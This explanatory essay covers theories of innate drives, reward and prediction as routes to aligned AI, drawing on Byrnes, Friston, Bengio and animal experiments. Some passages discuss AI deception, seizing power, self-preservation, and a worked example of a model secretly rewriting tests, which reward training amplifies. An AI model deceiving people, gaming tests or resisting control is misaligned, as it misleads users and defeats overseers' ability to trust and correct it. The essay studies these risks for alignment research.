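As with sympathy, imagination can trigger the reward. Someone who dresses in a style their friends like gets a little of it by picturing how they look to those friends. Byrnes wouldn't be surprised if a typical person did this 10,000 times a day, often without noticing. He thinks the resulting feeling is pride.

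Pride is important to his hopes for AI because it rewards present conduct. A machine that wants to impress someone tomorrow has a reason to plan ahead and perhaps to deceive them, whereas one that takes pride in honesty finds deceiving people unpleasant, whatever the deception might achieve. The difference also affects human control. A machine that only wanted people to be in charge eventually could seize power now and hand it back later, but that plan would be unattractive to a machine that wanted people to remain in charge throughout.

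Byrnes argues that desires of this kind don't directly lead to instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same means, such as gaining resources. But he thinks Approval Reward also produces ordinary goals about the future, including impressing people, so it would not remove the problem altogether.

Approval Reward also explains much bad behaviour. The wish for credit and the fear of blame lead people to pretend not to know about problems, soften bad news, flatter and lie. Powerful people tend to surround themselves with flatterers, both because they can choose their company and because those around them badly want their approval. A machine with this drive and more power than any human could likewise seek out people who praised it and ignore the rest. The drive also doesn't favour any particular norm, since someone whose friends admire ruthlessness can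 take pride in being ruthless.

Byrnes believes people still feel some reluctance to break a norm even when nobody could find out, because the situation resembles earlier ones in which they were caught. He compares this to the anxiety of sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside. But the reluctance may be slight, and people may overcome it.

Another reader argued that approval couldn't explain why people began to punish those who break norms. Punishing a liar earns approval only if others already see punishment as a sign that the punisher values honesty. Byrnes answered that the pattern could begin with an ordinary conflict. If one sister wants pizza and the other argues for sushi, the first may start to treat the second as an enemy and get angry. Everyone learns from such quarrels that people get angry at what they oppose, and after that, anger at a liar can show that someone values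 honesty. Byrnes admits that he hasn't worked out how a friend turns into an enemy. His answer also makes the enforcement of good norms depend partly on hostility, which complicates any plan to remove hostility from a machine.

### Hinton's maternal instinct

According to Marblestone, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has become more optimistic about AI because a mammal's maternal instinct lets a baby strongly control a mother who is far more intelligent and powerful than it is. Marblestone calls the idea "wacky-sounding" but thinks Byrnes's framework could turn it into a research programme, though a speculative one. Researchers could compare related species with different social instincts and look for the innate signals and Thought Assessors that cause those differences.

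Hinton's example of a mother and her baby is a good answer to the claim that greater intelligence must lead to control over the less intelligent, but it is a less attractive model of human control over machines. A baby can get food and comfort by crying, but it doesn't decide where the family lives, and its mother overrules it whenever she thinks she knows better. People in the baby's position might be safe and well cared for but have little say in their future.

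Maternal care is also selective. A mother devoted to her own child may do little for other people's children, and she may attack anyone who seems to threaten hers. Engineers would have to make the machine respond to all human beings as if they were its young, including adults who argue with it. Byrnes thinks love probably has separate circuits, so his two social rewards wouldn't provide this drive.

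### The argument from many opposing drives

In people, one drive often limits another. Byrnes thinks that sympathy gives us some motive to drug an unhappy friend, but that we usually refrain because we take pride in respecting other people's wishes. Chen and Macosko suggest that such opposition is a general feature of animal brains and that AI lacks it.

Chen and Macosko contrast reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to make language models helpful and safe, with the many opposing drives that evolution gave animals to keep one another in check. In this method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and those predictions become the reward. This happens after the language model has learned most of what it knows. Chen and Macosko propose that alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match its designers' intentions, may be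 hard because of "architectural under-specification", meaning that engineers are trying to direct powerful learners without the rich set of objectives that a brain has.

Opposing drives could plausibly restrain each other in simple cases. An animal that felt only hunger might keep eating while a predator approached, whereas fear would interrupt the meal. A machine with a drive to please its user might flatter less if it also had a drive against saying false things. But Chen and Macosko offer this as a suggestion at the end of a review, without an experiment that tests opposing drives in an AI system. They also credit Byrnes with inspiring their division of the brain, so their agreement with him is not independent support.

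Their own review also includes a cautionary example, the caribou, which time their migration by day length, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. Climate warming has put the two out of sync, but the caribou still migrate by day length, and none of their many other drives has corrected the mistake. Opposing drives help only if at least one still favors the right behavior when another fails, and a machine would face many situations for which no drive evolved.

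### Leaving out jealousy and dominance

Evolution also gave people jealousy, rage and the wish to dominate, so a faithful copy of human drives would include these. Byrnes would instead leave out or weaken the instincts behind spite, teenage rebellion and the lust for power, and he thinks at least some of them are separate enough for this to work. In his theory, for example, the wish to dominate comes from a "drive to feel feared" that is unrelated to the circuit for sympathy and approval.

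Spite and compassion share a circuit, but engineers could fix its friend-or-enemy setting at "friend" so that schadenfreude and provocation never arise. Engineers could also strengthen compassion, perhaps beyond the human range. The machine could still oppose a bully, because it would sympathise with the victims and could work out that stopping the bully would help them.

Byrnes has wavered on whether to build in spite. In his account, the brain sympathises with someone by briefly simulating that person's feelings, so a machine that had never felt spite might simulate a spiteful person badly. In 2025 he thought a machine might need a very low level of spite, perhaps only during training. By 2026 he favoured leaving out both schadenfreude and provocation, with some qualifications.

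The reward for approval is harder to edit because it produces helpfulness and pride in honesty as well as flattery and the pursuit of prestige. Turning it down would weaken the good effects along with the bad. Engineers might do better to control whose approval the machine wants, for instance by making it admire people who value frank criticism, though the machine could still change its mind about whom to admire.

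Yudkowsky points out that an AI would not come to hate its makers for giving it low status unless somebody had programmed that response. This is a good reason not to expect human resentment in a machine if engineers write its drives from scratch. It is less reassuring if they copy brain circuits they only partly understand, because they could copy the resentment without knowing it.

Even a successful edit might not last. Byrnes expects that in a world with many such machines, competition would pressure their owners to replace generous machines with ruthless, selfish ones. The ability to adjust a machine's drives would also make that easier.

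## Views that replace reward with prediction or imitation

Hawkins, Byrnes and LeCun disagree about which drives a machine needs, but all three separate what an agent knows from what it wants. Some researchers think prediction alone could supply both the knowledge and the wants, or that a useful system could predict without wanting anything. Large language models are another reason to doubt the separation, because by learning to predict what people write, they also learn to write as if they had human motives.

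### Goals as predictions

Active inference, a theory developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, starts from the fact that a living thing can survive only in a narrow range of conditions. A fish is nearly always in water, so it is very unlikely to be on land. The theory measures improbability as *surprise*, −ln P, where P is the probability of what the animal senses. Surprise in this sense need not involve any feeling. An animal that keeps surprise low stays within the conditions it can survive.

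An animal can reduce surprise by changing its expectations to fit what it senses, or by acting to bring about what it expects to sense. It can't calculate surprise exactly, because that would mean considering every possible cause of its sensations. Instead it minimises *free energy*, which is never smaller than surprise and which it can calculate from its own model of the world.

Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, tried this on the mountain-car problem, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning. A car has to park high on a hill, but its engine is too weak for a direct climb, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. A reinforcement learner would get a reward for parking. Friston and colleagues used no reward and trained their agent in another way:

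1. They built a training world with extra forces that carried the car to the parking place by a workable route.
2. The agent spent 16 trials in this world without acting. Random pushes knocked the car about, the forces brought it back, and the agent learned to expect this.
3. They removed the extra forces and let the agent use the engine. It still expected the car to reach the parking place, and it drove so as to make that happen, backing up the opposite slope first. A simulated wind made little difference.

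The experiment shows that an agent can pursue a goal without a number labelled "reward". But the experimenters chose the parking place and designed forces that demonstrated how to get there, so the experiment doesn't show that the goal came from prediction alone.

Friston and colleagues also suggested that dopamine might signal how confident the brain is in its predictions, instead of an error in predicted reward. When they lowered their agent's confidence, the car first rocked back and forth more than it needed to, then dithered at the bottom, and finally stopped trying. They compared this to the loss of movement in Parkinson's disease. Their suggestion could explain why new stimuli excite dopamine neurons even without a reward. But they did not fit it to recordings of single neurons, which the reward prediction error matches closely.

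### Turning a preference into a reward

Later versions of the theory give the agent a *preference distribution*, which assigns a probability to each thing it might observe. The agent treats the observations it prefers as the likely ones and acts to bring them about. Anyone can convert these preferences into rewards:

r(o) = ln P(o)

Here o is an observation and P(o) is its probability under the preferences. Suppose a robot's thermometer can read cold, mild or hot, and its designers set the preferences at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. A mild reading then has a value of ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22, and a cold or hot one has a value of ln 0.1 ≈ −2.30. Only the differences matter, so adding 2.30 to each value gives an equivalent reward of about 2.08 for mild and 0 for cold or hot.

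In the simplest case of active inference, the agent picks the action whose predicted results diverge least from its preferences, rather than simply maximising this reward. The divergence is the average of ln(Q/P), where Q is the probability the agent predicts for each reading and P is the probability its preferences give that reading.

| Action | Predicted readings | Average reward | Divergence |
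|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the shade | 50% cold, 50% mild | −1.26 | 0.57 |
| Sit in the sun | 90% mild, 10% hot | −0.43 | 0.11 |
| Go indoors | 100% mild | −0.22 | 0.22 |

A reinforcement learner would go indoors, where the average reward is highest, but the active inference agent would sit in the sun because its preferences include being hot a tenth of the time. If its designers changed the preferences to 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01, the divergence would be 0.15 in the sun and 0.02 indoors, so the agent would go indoors too.

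Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, prove a general version of this result, in which the plan with the least divergence also earns the most reward as the preferences concentrate on the most rewarding states. If several plans tie, the agent takes the one that keeps the most possible futures open. The standard method guarantees the best choice only when the agent plans one step ahead, but a newer method, sophisticated inference, guarantees it for any fixed number of steps. *Active inference* (2019) found that, in a simulated frozen-lake crossing, an active inference agent behaved almost exactly like a reinforcement learner that also tracked its uncertainty, once the experimenters had turned the rewards into preferences.

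The conversion also connects the theory to Keramati and Gutkin's formula for hunger. If an animal's preferences for body temperature follow a bell curve around 37 °C, ln P falls with the square of the distance from 37 °C. For a single need, their formula with exponents of 4 and 2 gives the same measure of discomfort.

Since the two theories can produce the same behaviour, the case for active inference depends partly on what it explains. Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?*, argue that reward theories are circular because they explain behaviour as maximising value and then define value as what the behaviour maximises. Active inference, they argue, can also explain where preferences come from, because learning and natural selection adjust them over longer periods. The criticism is fair to anyone who infers an animal's rewards from its choices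 and then uses those rewards to explain the same choices. It applies less to researchers who look for the source of reward in the hypothalamus, since they can test their claims by stimulating cells.

### Why not stay in a dark room?

One objection is that an agent that avoids surprise would do best in a dark, silent room where nothing happens. Friston and colleagues said in 2009 that their friends always raised it. They replied that people do seek out such a room when they go to bed, but nobody can stay there, because the body eventually runs short of water or sugar, and those states are surprising for a living body.

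Thornton, Friston and Clark debated the problem in a paper written as a conversation. Chris Thornton, an information theorist, argued that the theory is true by definition if it allows an animal to have any expectations, but predicts that animals will stay in a dark room if it rules out built-in ones. Friston answered by distinguishing input that varies little from input that the agent's model makes probable. A dark room offers little variety, but an animal whose model predicts light, food and movement will find it very surprising. Some animals live in caves, and their models predict darkness. Friston accepted that this is a tautology, and compared it to the one in natural selection, where animals exist because they are fit and are fit because they exist.

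Reviewing the textbook *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, the psychologist Lars-Gunnar Lundh (2026) thinks the objection fails because human models include a preference for light. But Lundh finds it odd to describe what an organism values as a belief about what is likely, especially in bacteria, and says that a description of how things are cannot replace a prescription of how they should be.

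In their original statement of the problem, Sun and Firestone (2020) pointed out that people dance, ride rollercoasters and give to charity. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) answered in *Curious Inferences* that an agent minimising its prediction errors over the long term will be curious, because exploring now improves its predictions later. This explains why an animal would leave the room to look around, but not why a dying patient takes a trip they have always wanted to take, or why people replay a favourite song.

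Another answer is that people's predictions are optimistic. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, suggest that the brain keeps predicting adequate blood sugar during a famine, and that the animal looks for food because this prediction fails. Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, respond by adding a nutrient drip and a thermostat to the dark room. Every bodily prediction would come true, but most people would still leave. One could say that they also predict seeing friends and going on hikes, but then "predictions" would just mean their desires.

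Sun and Firestone also raise the problem of pessimistic predictions. Someone who expects to drink too much at a party may ask friends to keep watch, but if predictions drove action, the expectation should make that person drink more. Van de Cruys and colleagues partly answer this by proposing that predictions differ in *precision*, or confidence, and that only some drive action. In a hunger striker, for instance, a political conviction temporarily has more precision than the prediction of a full stomach. This account can also describe the drinker, but it needs an independent way to tell which predictions act as goals. Klein, in *What do predictive coders want?*, considers the dark room a serious problem for any purely predictive account of motivation.

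Proponents accept that some of these predictions are innate. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that certain predictions about the body have high precision from the start, and *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives aversion to dehydration as an example of a prior belief that natural selection can supply. These predictions are innate drives by the definition used for reinforcement learners. They exist before learning, they make some outcomes better than others, and taking their logarithm turns them into rewards. The theory allows the hypothalamus to supply them.

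In active inference, the full calculation rewards an agent for reducing its uncertainty, so curiosity doesn't need a separate drive. But an engineer still has to choose the agent's preferences. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) notes that these agents generally can't learn what they should do, and that researchers have paid hardly any attention to how to specify it.

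In one experiment, agents with one of four kinds of preference had to cross a nine-square grid from corner to corner. Some agents had a preferred square for every step, and others preferred only the far corner. All ten agents with strong preferences for every step succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards, but they learned less about how the grid worked. Agents that preferred only the far corner failed more often but eventually found all six of the shortest routes. Designers of reward functions face the same choice between guiding a learner closely and letting it explore.

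A preferred square is also easy to specify, but a preference for a friend's happiness would have to refer to concepts the agent hasn't learned yet. Byrnes's Thought Assessors are meant to solve this problem. The Thousand Brains Project considers active inference compatible with its own theory but says that mathematical implementations of it usually struggle in real-world settings.

### Scientist AI

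Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, would rather build a system without goals than redescribe goals as predictions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, warns that current training methods can produce agents that deceive people or try to preserve themselves. As a safer foundation, it proposes Scientist AI, a system that would help people understand the world without acting in it. Researchers could use it to speed up their work, including work on AI safety, and it could serve as a guardrail for AI agents. For example, before an agent changed a hospital's software, Scientist AI might estimate the chance that the change would harm a patient, and a simple rule could block the change if that chance was too high.

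This resembles Hawkins's map, which shows routes but not which destination to choose. People would still have to decide which questions to ask, what counts as harm, and how much risk to accept.

Byrnes was once enthusiastic about a similar idea, a question-answering tool that learned only by self-supervised learning. By 2021 he was less enthusiastic, mainly because he no longer believed that a system without reward could become capable enough to matter. He also thought the design guaranteed less safety than he had hoped. He expected people to want robots that did their work for them, and he doubted that the world would agree to build only tools without very strong proof that agents would cause a catastrophe.

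He pictures the cortex as a large collection of small models that compete for influence. A model gains influence when its predictions come true, and also when it leads to reward. Without reward, models would gain influence only through accuracy, which gives the brain no basis for choosing between self-fulfilling predictions. "I will move my arm" and "I will keep my arm still" would each come true if the brain acted on it.

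The same applies to thoughts. Suppose a system is stuck on a hard equation. It could try a simpler case or think about the shapes of the letters. It will have whichever thought it predicts, so either prediction would be correct. By contrast, a reward for solving the equation would strengthen the habit of trying simpler cases. Byrnes concluded that a system without reward could give immediate answers, as he thought the language model GPT-3 did, but would struggle to learn when to break a problem into parts or abandon a dead end. He called himself sceptical but did not want to discourage others from trying.

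Byrnes's argument that reward is necessary now looks about half right. It works best for a system that predicts its own next thought. A language model in training instead predicts words that other people wrote, and its predictions can be checked against the text. Because people have written down proofs, arguments and failed attempts, the model can learn which step a person would try next. Imitation can therefore teach some of the strategies that Byrnes thought required reward.

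However, companies turned to reward to make their models better at long problems. As Patel described, they strengthen whatever a model did on the way to a correct solution, much of which was reasoning. This is very close to what Byrnes said was missing. The result supports his case for reward, but it doesn't support a need for anything like hunger, because the reward can be as simple as a point for a correct answer.

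A capable Scientist AI might therefore need some reward for its reasoning. Whether that reward would turn it into an agent depends partly on the questions used in training. If they all had settled answers, the AI could gain nothing by influencing the world. But if it were rewarded for accurate forecasts of bank failures, and the public read those forecasts, predicting a failure could cause it and so earn the reward.

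### Motives learned from text

Language models first go through *pretraining*, in which they predict the next word or part of a word in a huge collection of text. Training adjusts the model whenever its prediction differs from the real text, and no outcome is good or bad for the model. But the people who wrote the text had drives, and detecting them can help a model predict what comes next. For example, the next line of a tenant's letter to a landlord who has kept a deposit is easier to predict if the model detects that the tenant is angry and wants the money back. A model that has learned to do this can write such a letter itself, although it has never needed money for rent or food.

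Pretraining also avoids the problem of connecting innate reactions to learned concepts. A brain somehow has to link the idea of debt to innate circuits that don't represent money. Text already contains this link, because people who write about their debts also write about worry, shame and relief. A model can therefore learn how people react to debt without having the circuits that produce the reaction.

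A pretrained model's prediction of what a person would write is also what it writes. Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and stresses how much it differs from imitation among people. In his theory, a 13-year-old copies a 17-year-old because an innate drive makes copying rewarding. A pretrained model needs no such drive. It can imitate cruelty as well as kindness, so pretraining alone doesn't determine which motives it will usually display.

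### What reward adds to imitation

Developers use reinforcement learning to make some of these imitated behaviours more common. Human feedback rewards answers that people like, and automatic tests reward solutions that work. Both methods add a reward function that pretraining lacked.

Many versions of this training also penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If such training runs to its optimum, each response ends up with a probability proportional to

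old probability × e^(r/k)

where r is the reward and k is the strength of the penalty. This is the relation between preferences and rewards in active inference again, except that it starts from the model's imitated habits.

Suppose developers ask a model to repair a program that is beyond its ability. Having learned from people, it admits failure 99.9 percent of the time and secretly rewrites the test 0.1 percent of the time. Further training then gives a reward of 1 for passing the test and 0 for admitting failure, with a penalty for departing from the behavior learned from people. After this training, the model would cheat 0.7 percent of the time if the penalty were strong (k = 0.5) and 96 percent of the time if it were weak (k = 0.1). If the model could also repair the program honestly, both ways of passing would earn the same reward, so training would not change the ratio of honest repairs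 to cheating.

The invented numbers illustrate how both sides could be right about different systems. A model can keep human habits when its training stays close to imitation. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes says that chatbots have led many people to think of obeying instructions sensibly as a solved problem. A coding assistant asked to make sure that a file has no memory leaks (memory that a program takes and never releases) doesn't usually delete all the code, although an empty file has no leaks. It has learned from human text what such a request means. On this view, a developer doesn't need to build circuits for sympathy or honesty, because the model already has the concepts and later training only has to favour them.

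Byrnes accepts that language models may get this benefit, but he expects it to disappear in agents that learn mainly from reward. People want such agents because the agents find solutions nobody has thought of. Byrnes sees no principled difference between a clever solution and a loophole in the instructions, so he thinks a method that finds one will also find the other.

Byrnes adds that the good behaviour of language models comes with a limit, which is that they can't work things out far beyond what people already know. That limit looks doubtful now that models have proved theorems that no person had proved. Imitated values may be compatible with more ability than he expected. Alternatively, the new ability may come largely from reward, in which case his worry applies to language models too.

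Byrnes also doubts that imitated values would survive continual learning. Suppose an agent has learned from people to value honesty at 2, but its reward function never rewards honesty. Each honest act then produces a reward prediction error equal to minus the current value. With a learning rate of 0.2, the value falls to 1.6 after one act, 1.28 after two and about 0.2 after ten. The imitated value was only an initial estimate of reward, which the agent revises with experience. To make the value last, engineers would need a reward function that kept rewarding honesty, and Byrnes looks to human social drives for a model of one.

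This argument is strong for an agent that never stops learning from reward, but weaker for a language model whose developers stop the reward training or keep mixing it with imitation. Marblestone points out in his Asterisk essay that current AI systems stop learning once training ends. Many researchers think that a large enough model won't need to keep learning or to have a separate world model. If they are right, Marblestone concedes, Byrnes's model of the brain has little relevance to AI safety. If capable machines do need brain-like learning, he expects them to need at least a simple steering subsystem and something like Thought Assessors.

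The concession may go slightly too far, because developers who add reinforcement learning to a language model still have to decide what to reward. But they can use a second language model to assess whether an answer is honest, which evolution could not do. Byrnes has allowed that a trained network could do the steering subsystem's job, but he wondered what examples would teach it to recognise a machine that accepts correction. Human text contains very few examples of such machines, though it contains many of honesty.

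## Whether a learner can become competent without built-in drives

The Thousand Brains Project expects that a few built-in rules for moving about will be enough to get a learner started, whereas Byrnes expects that the learner will need innate drives. Animal experiments are relevant to this disagreement because researchers can sometimes take away a reward, a chemical signal or a part of the brain, and then test separately what the animal knows and what it does.

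### Rats that learned a maze without food

In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats through a maze with 14 T-shaped junctions. Each rat made one trip a day. One group found food at the end every time and got steadily better. A second group never found any and improved only slightly. A third group found no food until day 11. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, on day 12 these rats did as well as the first group. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the third group had already known the layout but had lacked a reason to use it. Psychologists call this latent learning.

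The change took only one rewarded trip, which is too fast for a rat that stored only a value for each junction and updated it by the simplest form of temporal difference learning. The food on day 11 would raise the value of the last junction, the next trip would pass some of that value to the junction before it, and the value of the first junction would not rise until the fourteenth rewarded trip. A rat with a map of the maze could change after one trip, because it would only have to learn that the end of the maze now had food in it.

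The Thousand Brains Project cites Tolman's rats as evidence that mammals learn models of the world without reward signals. The experiment supports a slightly weaker claim, that they can do so without food. *Tell me why*, an article on episodic memory, attributes the second group's slight improvement to the small reward of getting out of the maze, and the third group got that reward too. *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* (Jensen, 2006) reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and found persistent errors, including the claim that these experiments prove unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement. Tolman and Honzik withheld food, but the rats still had all their drives, including whatever made them walk down unfamiliar corridors.

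There is also some doubt about how good the rats' map was. In a later experiment with a "sunburst" maze, Tolman trained rats to reach food by a roundabout route, then blocked that route and offered them many straight paths in different directions. Many rats took a path that pointed roughly towards the food, and the result became famous as evidence that rats can work out shortcuts. Duvelle and Grieves, in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, pooled the attempts to repeat the experiment and found that the result replicates poorly, with little evidence of shortcutting. This doesn't affect the 1930 result, because a rat can know which way to turn at each junction without knowing the direction of the food.

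### Mice without dopamine

A more drastic experiment removes dopamine, the signal that carries reward prediction errors. Researchers in Richard Palmiter's laboratory at the University of Washington bred mice that cannot make dopamine by disabling the gene for an enzyme that dopamine neurons need. The pups seem normal at birth, but they eat and move less and less, and they starve to death at about three weeks even with tasty food beside them. Injections of L-dopa, which the brain converts to dopamine, keep them alive. According to *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes*, restoring dopamine in the striatum to 10 percent of its normal level is enough for normal feeding.

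A mouse that hardly moves can't show what it has learned, so the researchers gave some of the mice caffeine, which gets them walking and eating without dopamine. In one experiment the mice explored a T-shaped maze with food in one arm. On caffeine they chose an arm at random, though they ate the food when they came across it. The researchers then gave them L-dopa, and the mice preferred the correct arm on the first day. They must have learned where the food was while they had no dopamine. *Espresso reward learning, hold the dopamine* (2005), a commentary on the experiment, concludes that an animal can learn about rewards and like them without dopamine, and needs it specifically for wanting them.

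The same laboratory then found a task that the mice could not learn. Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues (2006), in *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning*, first taught ten dopamine-deficient mice, on L-dopa, that pressing either of two levers produced a food pellet. They then changed the rules:

1. For 12 days only one lever worked, and lights blinked above it. Five mice had L-dopa before each session and five had caffeine. The L-dopa mice came to prefer the working lever. The caffeine mice did not, and they took longer and longer to collect the pellets they had earned.
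2. For another 12 days all ten mice had L-dopa. If the caffeine mice had secretly learned which lever worked, they should have preferred it at once, as in the maze. Instead they learned it gradually.

These mice learned somewhat faster than the first group had, so they may have learned something while on caffeine. The groups were also small, at five mice each, and caffeine may interfere with this kind of learning. The mice may also have wandered for so long between pressing the lever and finding the pellet that they never connected the two.

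Still, the contrast between the tasks makes sense if the brain learns in two ways. A world model can store the fact that there is food in the left arm without any reward signal. Learning to favour one lever over another depends more on strengthening an action that led to reward, which is dopamine's role in temporal difference accounts of learning. Robinson and colleagues say only that there are several kinds of reward learning and that these probably depend on dopamine to different degrees.

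In another experiment, they used a virus to restore dopamine mainly to the dorsal (upper) striatum in 13 mice. These mice learned the lever task as well as 11 normal mice. The researchers later tested seven mice from each group on harder schedules, which eventually required 300 presses for six pellets, and the treated mice worked as hard as the normal ones.

Dopamine-deficient mice may starve partly because they eat clumsily, not only because they are indifferent to food. Fujita, Hagino and colleagues (2017), in *Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice*, filmed adult mice 24 and 72 hours after their last dose of L-dopa, with six mice in each group. During the first six hours of darkness, when mice are most active, the dopamine-deficient mice went to a soft gel food about as often as normal mice and spent about as long at it. But they swallowed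 less, and a mouse that missed its injection for a day lost more than a gram. They also had trouble with hard pellets. Fujita and colleagues think the mice kept their motivation to eat.

None of these mice had a damaged hypothalamus, so it could presumably still detect that the body was short of energy, but a major route from that signal to learning and action was missing. The classic experiments that did damage the hypothalamus also cut dopamine fibres that pass through it from the midbrain. In the 1950s, researchers found that rats stopped eating and drinking after damage to the lateral hypothalamus on both sides of the brain, and many took this area to be the feeding centre. Later work showed that cutting the dopamine fibres accounts for part of the effect.

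### Patients who act only when someone prompts them

In the 1980s French neurologists described patients who had lost nearly all initiative but very little of their intelligence. One was a 60-year-old professor who had once started work at three in the morning. After small strokes in both caudate nuclei, which are part of the striatum, he would sit opposite his doctor in silence until he heard a question, and then answer it briefly and well. He said he had been thinking of nothing in the meantime. He wasn't sad, bored or anxious. Another patient, a 19-year-old woman with damage to the pallidum from carbon monoxide, lay down under an umbrella on a beach. When the shade moved, she stayed where she was and got badly sunburnt.

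*Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* calls the condition loss of psychic self-activation. It typically follows damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain. Outside stimulation reverses it temporarily. Some patients have no other cognitive problem, but long-term studies have found little recovery of initiative.

*Disconnecting force from money* describes an experiment on what these patients lack. Thirteen patients with damage to the striatum and pallidum squeezed a hand grip, as did 13 people with Parkinson's disease who were not taking medication. In one task the experimenters told them how hard to squeeze, and the two groups did equally well. In the other, a harder squeeze won more money. Only the Parkinson's patients adjusted their force to the amount on offer, although skin conductance, a measure of slight sweating, responded to larger sums as much in the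 patients with lesions as in the other group. So the patients with lesions seem to have registered that more money was better, but this no longer affected how hard they tried.

These patients show that a person can keep a great deal of knowledge after losing the motivation to use it. That fits both Hawkins's comparison of the cortex to a map and his admission that a neocortex without motivation might do nothing. But their cases are poor evidence that anyone could acquire such knowledge without drives, because the professor acquired his over decades when his drives worked very well.

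In both kinds of lesion, the damage was also in the wrong place to show clearly what a person without a hypothalamus would be like. Byrnes assigns the striatum to the learning subsystem, so on his account the caudate strokes spared the source of reward and damaged one of the parts that learn from it. The pallidum is a different case, because Chen and Macosko count a region of that name as part of the brain's reward function.

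### Animals without a cortex

The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker (2007) reviewed studies of animals whose cortex had been surgically removed, leaving the hypothalamus and brainstem in place. Rats that lose their cortex soon after birth grow up able to walk, groom, swim, eat and defend themselves. They can mate with normal partners, and the females can raise young. According to Science News' *Consciousness in the Raw*, Merker cites 40 years of studies in which both cats and rats showed relatively few behavioural problems.

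Rats without a cortex control their tongues and jaws badly, care for their young less well, stop hoarding food, and have trouble locating things they can't see. The losses are worst in tasks that need planning or a detailed model of the world. Even so, these rats are strong evidence that much of ordinary animal competence depends on the older, subcortical structures.

But these rats still have a striatum and a cerebellum, both of which learn, so they don't rely on instinct alone. They can master some simple learning tasks about as readily as normal rats. Competence for a rat is also mostly a matter of eating, mating and avoiding danger, which the innate circuits evolved to handle, so rats without a cortex provide little evidence about what a theorem-proving machine needs.

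Researchers cannot remove an animal's hypothalamus and brainstem to see what the cortex learns without them, because those structures also keep the animal breathing. In a simulation, researchers can give an agent any drives, or none.

### Simulations that evolve a reward function

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1991), David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated a small world of agents with plants to eat and carnivores to avoid. Each agent inherited two neural networks: one that scored how good its current situation was and stayed fixed for life, and one that selected its actions and changed through learning. The agent's reward at each moment was the change in the score. If a step towards a plant raised the score from 0.3 to 0.5, the reward was 0.2 and the agent became more likely to take such steps.

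Ackley and Littman let evolution shape what their agents liked, without telling them that plants were good. Agents reproduced, with mutations, if they collected enough energy before starving or meeting a carnivore. At first some were born liking plants and others liking walls, but the useful likings spread over the generations. Populations that both evolved and learned tended to last longer than those that did only one. Agents in the populations that only learned still had innate judgements, but evolution had never improved them.

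Early in the history of a long-lasting population, selection preserved the genes that made agents judge plants to be good, because agents used that judgement to learn to approach them. Much later, selection preserved genes for approaching plants directly. Once agents approached plants from birth, an innate judgement that plants were good mattered less, and the genes for that judgement began to drift. This is an example of the Baldwin effect, in which abilities that animals first have to learn gradually become innate. The innate drive was most valuable when the agents still had most to learn, which agrees with Byrnes's suggestion that engineers could switch off a machine's curiosity later in training.

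### Why the best reward may include more than the goal

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto (2009) found in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that it can be a mistake to reward an agent only for achieving its purpose. An engineer who knows exactly what that purpose is might expect such a reward to work better than one found by trial and error, as evolution's rewards were.

Singh and colleagues' agent lives on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. It gets hungry again one step after each meal. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and after a drink it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty at each step. They measure success by how much of its life the agent spends not hungry, and thirst doesn't count against it. They then test many reward functions, let agents learn from each one for a lifetime, and see which agents spend the least time hungry.

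The obvious reward function gives 1 when the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise. The best reward functions found also took account of thirst, so that being hungry and thirsty was worse than being only hungry.

The reason is that a beginner rarely eats. Suppose the food and water are in opposite corners, ten moves apart. Even an agent that drinks and then walks straight to the food has only a 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 percent chance of arriving without being thirsty again, and a beginner has an even lower chance because it wanders. Until it happens to eat, the obvious reward function gives it 0 for every action, so all its reward prediction errors are 0 and it learns nothing about water.

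A reward function that also counts thirst might, with invented numbers, give −1 for each step on which the agent is hungry and thirsty, −0.5 if it is only hungry, and +1 if it isn't hungry. A hungry and thirsty agent is standing at the water and values every action at 0. If it moves away, the error is −1, and with a learning rate of 0.2 the value of moving away falls to −0.2. If it drinks, the error is −0.5 and the value of drinking falls only to −0.1. After trying each action once, it prefers to drink. It still hasn't eaten, but it now spends more time in a condition in which it could.

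The thirst term has to be the right size. If being free of thirst were worth more than food, the agent would stay beside the water and go hungry.

A second experiment is even closer to the problem of the program that must invent a solar cell. The agent has to learn to open boxes to get food. In one version, food appears only in the second half of the agent's life, so nothing it does in the first half can immediately affect its success. The best reward functions in that version also rewarded opening boxes. Agents that had them opened empty boxes during the first half and had already learned how to get the food when it appeared. This behavior came from a built-in reward for one particular action that would later be useful, though an observer might have called it curiosity or play.

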